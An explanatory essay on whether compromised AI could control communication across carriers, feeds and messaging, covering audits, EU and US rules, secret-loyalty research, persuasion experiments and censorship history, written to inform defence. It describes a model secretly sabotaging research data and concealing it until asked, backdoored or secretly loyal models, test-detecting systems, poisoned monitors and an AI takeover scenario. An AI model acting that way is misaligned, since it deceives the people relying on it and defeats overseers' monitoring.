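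People at high risk need a way to check their own calls, which is another reason to keep the original audio on the phone. A carrier can also test each new version of the model on recordings of consenting officials' voices before using it. Both kinds of test should look like ordinary traffic. Volkswagen's diesel cars met emissions limits in the laboratory for years because their software detected the test, and a translation model could detect a carrier's test numbers even more easily.

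### Opening up the feed

Audits of ranking systems face the same difficulty, because an attacker may suppress a post for only some users. The EU's Digital Services Act gives outsiders several ways to examine these systems. Its strictest rules apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

These platforms must pay for an independent audit every year. The first reports, published in late 2024, gave the public an outside verdict on compliance with each legal duty. A platform that receives a negative verdict has a month to explain how it will respond. But the platform chooses the auditor, and the audits mostly examine compliance over a whole year. An insider could set a hidden multiplier for the week before an election and remove it afterwards. To catch that, an auditor would need logs of every change, stored where the insider can't edit them.

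Since October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator have had a separate right to request internal data to study risks such as election manipulation. They can use it to compare how the ranker treated similar posts. Platforms must also give researchers access to data that is already public. In December 2025 the European Commission issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X, partly for obstructing that access. The other grounds were X's misleading blue ticks and its inadequate archive of advertisements. The fine did not establish that X's ranker was biased.

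The Act also requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that doesn't use a profile of the user. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users choose such a feed permanently, after the digital rights group Bits of Freedom complained that Facebook and Instagram kept switching back to the profiled one. A feed without profiling can still be biased, since it may rank posts by popularity, but it is easier to audit. Two new accounts in the same place should see nearly the same posts, so unexplained differences stand out. Gauthier and colleagues' experiment suggests, however, that switching may not undo the profiled feed's past influence.

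Bluesky, a social network, lets users choose who ranks the posts they see. Anyone can run a feed service, which reads the network's public stream of posts and returns an ordered list. Bluesky's app then fetches and displays those posts. If Alice suspects that one feed hides complaints about hospitals, she can switch to another without losing her contacts. Because the stream is public, a researcher can also work out which posts a feed left out.

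Letting users choose their feeds limits how much one compromised ranker can do, but some central points of control remain. Bluesky's own servers could still fail to show a post that the chosen feed had selected. A feed's operator may be dishonest or depend on the same language model as its competitors. Users who keep the default feed get little benefit.

### When a system has to be switched off

None of these checks restores service after an outage. That requires a second channel that doesn't depend on the first. Suppose two services are each unavailable 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down 0.01% of the time. If half of each one's downtime comes from a supplier they share, both are down at least 0.5% of the time, or 50 times as often. The shared supplier may be a cloud company, a maker of core-network software or, increasingly, the provider of an AI model.

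In July 2022, a faulty configuration change at the Canadian carrier Rogers cut off more than 12 million customers. Many people could not reach emergency services, and the country's debit card system failed because it relied on Rogers. The carrier's engineers also lost their management network, and staff who used Rogers phones struggled to reach each other. Rogers needed SIM cards from its competitors to coordinate the repair.

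A hospital can prepare by keeping phones from a second carrier and checking that the two carriers don't share a core supplier or cables. It can also keep radios that work without any carrier. For translation, it should be able to fall back on a human interpreter it can reach without the AI service.

A carrier also needs to be able to run its network without its AI agents. Staff must have an off switch that the agents can't disable, a saved network configuration that the agents can't edit, and enough practice to use both. Without practice, engineers who have only supervised agents for years may no longer know how to do the work themselves.

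### What the law requires in late 2026

Telecom carriers in the EU fall under NIS2, a 2022 cybersecurity directive that requires them to manage risks, including those from suppliers, and to plan how to keep services running. They must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. Fines for the most important organisations can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Many member states were late to write the directive into national law, and Luciani notes that enforcement remains uneven.

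NIS2 covers a carrier's AI only as one part of its systems. EN 304 223, a standard that the European standards body ETSI published in January 2026, deals with AI directly. Its 13 principles cover an AI system from design to retirement and address threats including data poisoning and indirect prompt injection. The standard is voluntary unless a contract or law makes it binding. The EU's AI Act contains cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems, which may include some network agents, but those requirements do not apply yet.

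FCC rules require American carriers to sign calls on their internet-based networks and take reasonable steps to keep illegal calls out. Carriers must also protect customers' call records and report large outages. In January 2025, after Salt Typhoon, the FCC went further and ruled that an existing wiretapping law obliged carriers to secure their networks against intruders. It withdrew the ruling that November under new leadership.

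These rules mainly concern intrusions, outages and false caller numbers. None of them specifically requires a translation service to keep the original words, compare its output with a second system, or test for changes that only one person's voice triggers. A false translation that led to a patient's injury might count as a significant incident under NIS2, but the carrier only has to report incidents it knows about.

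## Could one compromised AI control communication across many platforms?

Someone who distrusts one service can usually turn to another. If Alice thinks a feed is hiding her posts, she can phone her neighbours. That stops working if the same compromised AI handles both the feed and the phone calls.

In the most extreme scenario, one model, or many copies of it, serves several phone carriers, messaging apps and social media feeds, and alters or withholds messages so that people can't learn of a danger or organise against it. Suppose a city's drinking water is contaminated and the governor wants to hide this until after an election. The feeds push down posts about stomach illness. Inbox summaries leave out a laboratory's warning. Call translation changes "Don't drink it" to "You can drink it". When residents plan a protest, their phone assistants show them different meeting times.

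Nobody has demonstrated such a system, even in a laboratory, so the scenario is *argued only*. The controller could be a person, like the governor, or the AI itself, if it pursued a goal its developers did not intend.

### Coups and secret loyalties

People who plan coups have long tried to seize radio and television stations. In Turkey in July 2016, soldiers occupied the state broadcaster and made a presenter read their statement. President Erdoğan then appeared by phone video call on a private channel that the plotters did not control and asked people to go into the streets, which they did.

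Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could let a very small group seize power. Past coups needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse to take part, but AI systems could replace many of them. The three dangers they describe are AI that is secretly loyal to someone, AI that openly obeys one leader, and a few people having exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

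*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without operators, auditors or users knowing. The paper reports that a deployed frontier model systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This resembles what users found in July 2025, when xAI's Grok 4 searched for Elon Musk's posts before answering such questions. That behaviour was visible and may have been accidental, so it is weak evidence that anyone has deliberately built a secret loyalty into a product. *AI Integrity* (2026) places sophisticated secret loyalties among the hardest attacks it covers, and lists foreign states, employees and AI company executives among those who might attempt one.

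In *AI 2027* (2025), a fictional forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, the AI acts for itself. In one of its two endings, companies and governments come to trust a misaligned superintelligence, which later kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin argues that people could defend themselves against such weapons only if the AI lacked enough control of the "global infosphere" to stop them wanting to. They would also need physical security run by local authorities outside the AI's control, and systems that the AI could not hack all at once.

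Controlling communication across many platforms would require many suppliers to use the same compromised model, or models with the same hidden loyalty. The models would need permission to change or withhold messages, and a way to coordinate. Their false information would have to remain convincing when people compared notes, and all of this would have to last long enough to matter.

### How many services share a model?

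The supply of AI models is concentrated. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic received 40% of companies' spending on language models accessed over the internet, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so its ranking deserves some caution, but the three companies' combined share was 88%. Synergy Research Group estimated that Amazon had about 29% of the cloud computing market in the third quarter of 2025, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%.

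Some models are already used in several parts of the communications system. Google's Gemini runs in Deutsche Telekom's network agent and summarises mail in Gmail. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Apple's next generation of models would be based on Gemini.

Even so, a concentrated market does not give one supplier control over everything a person uses. Suppose each service picks its supplier independently, with probabilities equal to Menlo's shares. The chance that three services all pick the same one of the three leading companies is

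$$0.40^3+0.27^3+0.21^3\approx9\%$$

For five services it falls to about 1%. Companies copy each other and buy through the same cloud providers, so their choices are not independent and the true figures are probably higher. But Meta and X mostly use their own companies' models, and T-Mobile's translator uses several. Someone who uses WhatsApp, X and Gmail therefore already depends on three developers.

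Sharing a cloud provider creates a different weakness. On October 20, 2025, a fault at Amazon's cloud service disrupted Signal, Snapchat and many other services, stopping messages without exposing or changing them. A compromised cloud provider could cause a similar outage, but everyone would notice.

### The price of reading everything

Cost used to protect people from mass surveillance of what they said. It no longer does. Suppose 50 million people each send 40 messages of 30 tokens a day:

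$$50{,}000{,}000\times40\times30=60\ \text{billion tokens}$$

Reading them would cost $6,000 a day at an assumed $0.10 per million tokens. Google's list price for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and fast model, was $0.25 per million input tokens at its release in March 2026, which makes the daily cost $15,000. Having the model write a five-token label for each message would add 10 billion output tokens a day at $1.50 per million, or another $15,000. The total is about $11 million a year, or 22 cents per person. Instructions to the model would add something, though one set can cover a large batch of messages.

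Any government could afford this, and so could many companies. The main obstacle is access, because end-to-end encryption prevents the carrier and the chat company's server from reading messages. Permission to change messages is even rarer than access to them, and though an AI translator has it, most network agents do not. To alter an encrypted chat, the AI would have to run on one of the phones, for instance as part of the operating system or as an assistant that reads messages aloud.

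### How copies could act together

Copies of one model do not need to communicate to behave alike. If someone has trained the model to suppress criticism of a governor, each copy can do so independently, wherever it runs. This kind of attack is simple when the attacker knows the subject in advance.

A subject like contaminated water is harder to handle, because the attacker may not have foreseen it when the model was trained. The copies would have to recognise that a new subject threatens their principal, the person they secretly serve, and respond in compatible ways. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* classifies loyalties by how broadly they activate, from a fixed trigger to the model's continuous judgement of the situation, and by how freely the model chooses its actions. The cross-platform scenario needs a model that ranks high on both.

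Experiments have tested only narrow forms of this threat. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three sizes of the open model Qwen-2.5 to favour one politician. When a user held extreme views and acting on them would help this politician, the models encouraged the user to act, even violently. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants. In new test conversations, the models showed this loyalty about 70% of the time when those conditions were met, at most 2.5% of the time when the user did not hold such views, and at most 1% of the time when the conversation concerned a different politician.

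Lamerton and Roger then tried to find the loyalty by questioning the models, as an outside auditor would. Five standard techniques found nothing unless the auditor already knew which politician to ask about, and even then the best result was 17%. Searching the training data, which a developer can do but a carrier that rents the model cannot, worked better. Another AI model could pick out the poisoned conversations, though less precisely as they became a smaller part of the data.

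The grade *shown in the laboratory* applies only to a narrow loyalty in a chatbot. The models had 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and did not alter anyone's messages. A simple backdoor with a fixed trigger took far less training than the loyalty did, which suggests that a loyalty flexible enough to manage an unforeseen crisis would be harder to build.

An attacker who controlled the services directly could avoid the problem by sending every copy new instructions. But the attacker would need a route into several companies' systems to send each instruction, and investigators could discover any of those routes.

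### When people compare notes

An altered message can contradict evidence outside the AI's reach. For example, Alice may show Bob her phone, where the message she sent differs from the one he received. A doctor may ask why nobody followed a warning she remembers sending.

Scale makes such discoveries likely. In a population that sends two billion messages a day, altering 1% means 20 million false messages. If people compare only one in a million of those with the original, they will find

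$$20{,}000{,}000\times\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}=20$$

discrepancies a day. Most people would blame a fault, but the complaints would concern the same subject, and a journalist or engineer could connect them. Withholding messages leaves fewer contradictions than rewriting them, and an attack on a few dozen organisers would leave fewer still. That makes a narrow attack much more believable than one that deceives a whole country.

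The AI must also keep lying when someone questions it. In an experiment described by Anthropic, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to a piece of AI research it was supposed to carry out. It secretly replaced some of the necessary data with zeros, let the run appear successful, and admitted this only when asked directly. A model can therefore secretly alter work without an attacker's instructions, but a direct question may expose it. A model trained to keep a secret could well be harder to expose this way.

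### Hours can be enough

How long the deception must last depends on its purpose. A coup may need it for one night, and hiding water contamination until an election may take a week. To keep a population permanently ignorant, the deception would have to survive years of audits, staff changes and new models.

Users noticed the edit to Grok's prompt within hours, while spies who only copied data stayed inside an Asian telecom company for more than four years. The time needed to detect an AI that changes messages is likely to fall between these, since its victims see the results but may not understand them.

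*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* argues that robust monitoring can restrict a secretly loyal model to subtle, low-stakes actions, but that an attacker who can reach the training process might also compromise the monitor. The post cites work by Bowers and colleagues (2026) in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to put a backdoor into a classifier that screens an AI's inputs and outputs.

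### Could the AI simply persuade everyone?

An AI that could talk people out of their fears would not need to hide the laboratory's warning. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on AI persuasion, from four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told participants whether their partner was a person or an AI. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. Among the human persuaders, the ordinary online workers could earn a £10 bonus, while the other groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters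 had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last lead comes from a comparison within one experiment, so it cannot be added to the others. The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

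The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation was a good predictor of its persuasive effect, and accurate claims were no more persuasive than false ones. Participants were also bad at noticing when their partner made things up.

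When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders no longer had a measurable effect, and there was no measurable effect on a new donation either.

These results are weak evidence about what an AI could achieve by altering other people's messages. The AI in the experiments argued openly, in its own words, with strangers who had agreed to a long chat. A forged text from Alice has to look like hers, so it must be short, and the AI lost its lead when messages were short. Bob's trust in his sister might make a forgery more effective than a stranger's argument, but the experiments did not test that. The participants also had no friend at hand arguing the other side. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that a persuasive AI may fail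 to reach the people it is meant to persuade. A compromised intermediary already reaches them, so persuasion and control of the channel would be more dangerous together than either is alone.

### What governments have managed without AI

Governments have more power over networks than most attackers could expect to gain, so their record at controlling communication is a useful test. Their bluntest method is the internet shutdown, and the digital rights group Access Now counted 296 shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024.

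Shutdowns can backfire. Egypt cut off almost all internet access and mobile phone service on January 28, 2011, during protests against President Mubarak. In *Media Disruption and Revolutionary Unrest* (2014), Navid Hassanpour found that protests in Cairo spread that day from Tahrir Square to many other places. He argues that people who could not follow events from home went out to see for themselves. Mubarak resigned two weeks later. Iran's shutdown of January 2026, by contrast, helped conceal a crackdown in which more than 3,000 people died by the government's own count. Some Iranians got reports out through smuggled Starlink satellite terminals, which the authorities tried to jam.

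China's system is more selective and has lasted much longer. In *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts studied posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media sites. Censors left up a good deal of harsh criticism but deleted posts about events that could bring people together in the streets. Citizen Lab reported in 2016 that, for accounts registered with mainland Chinese phone numbers, the messaging app WeChat blocked messages containing certain keywords without telling the sender or the receiver. Secretly withholding private messages on a huge scale is therefore *observed in the wild*, although WeChat's operator did it under government rules and with simple keyword lists.

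China's internet censorship works partly because many people don't try to get around it. For *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet. Nearly half never used it, and the others spent almost no time on foreign news. When the researchers temporarily encouraged students to read such news, those students kept reading it afterwards. So a censor can succeed by making information slightly inconvenient to get, if people don't know what they are missing.

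Censorship can backfire when people notice it. William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts (2018) found that when China suddenly blocked Instagram in September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong, millions of users got software for evading censorship, which also gave them access to Twitter and Facebook. In November 2022, after a deadly fire in the city of Urumqi, protests against COVID restrictions spread to many Chinese cities. People mirrored videos or filmed them from another screen to get past the filters, and held up blank sheets of paper. The government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks, though the spread of the virus and the economic damage may have mattered as much as the protests.

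### Would AI remove these limits?

Most of the evasions in these cases worked because the censor was crude. A keyword list misses a mirrored video or a new nickname for a politician, but a capable model could often recognise both. It could also work out from an innocent-looking chat that people plan to meet, and delay only the message that names the place. Chen and Yang's result suggests that quiet omission would be effective, and it avoids the alarm that a shutdown or a sudden block sets off. Such tools may already be in development. In March 2025, TechCrunch reported on a leaked dataset of 133,000 examples for training a language model to flag content sensitive to the Chinese government. The leak did not show how well the model worked.

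Even perfect control of messages leaves people free to talk face to face. On October 9, 1989, about 70,000 people marched in Leipzig, East Germany, where the state ran the press and the secret police tapped phones. Many had gathered at churches, where regular Monday prayers gave them a time and place to meet without any announcement. Contaminated water also makes people ill whatever messages they receive, and doctors and laboratory staff see the results first-hand.

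News travels slowly this way. Suppose 100 people know about the water, and everyone who knows tells one new person in conversation each day. The number doubles daily, so it reaches a million after about

$$\log_2\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{100}\approx13\ \text{days}$$

In practice it would take longer, because people mostly talk to others who have already heard. Face-to-face talk could therefore defeat a permanent cover-up but still be too slow for an election a week away. News would spread faster in a city with a regular meeting place, a local radio station and a few satellite phones.

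Buterin favours a more fragmented internet, with no single dominant source of information, and AI that runs on people's own devices and serves their interests. His example is Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that runs on the phone and scans for scams and rumours. He concedes that giving everyone such tools quickly would be very hard, but thinks protecting politicians, civil servants and others who make the crucial decisions may be enough. He also calls his arguments speculative.

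Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, objects that in the AI 2027 scenario nobody has learned how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so there would be no loyal defender. He also expects the leading AI to use its head start to absorb or sabotage its rivals. In the same discussion, Abram Demski doubts that more companies would help, because they would train their models with similar methods on similar data. Lukas Finnveden adds that several misaligned superintelligences might cooperate against people and share the gains. Tom Davidson is more hopeful. He thinks a trustworthy AI six months behind could still be useful, since both a takeover and the defences against it would take years. He sees this as a reason not to merge all advanced AI work into one project.

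These objections are strong against the superintelligence in *AI 2027* but much weaker against a compromised translator or feed. Ordinary software can detect that two copies of a message differ, even if the attacker is more intelligent than the defender, and encrypted messengers already reject altered texts automatically. Resisting a brilliant argument and noticing that a message never arrived are much harder to automate. A second AI could help with both, but only if it comes from a different developer and receives its information by a route that the first AI does not control.
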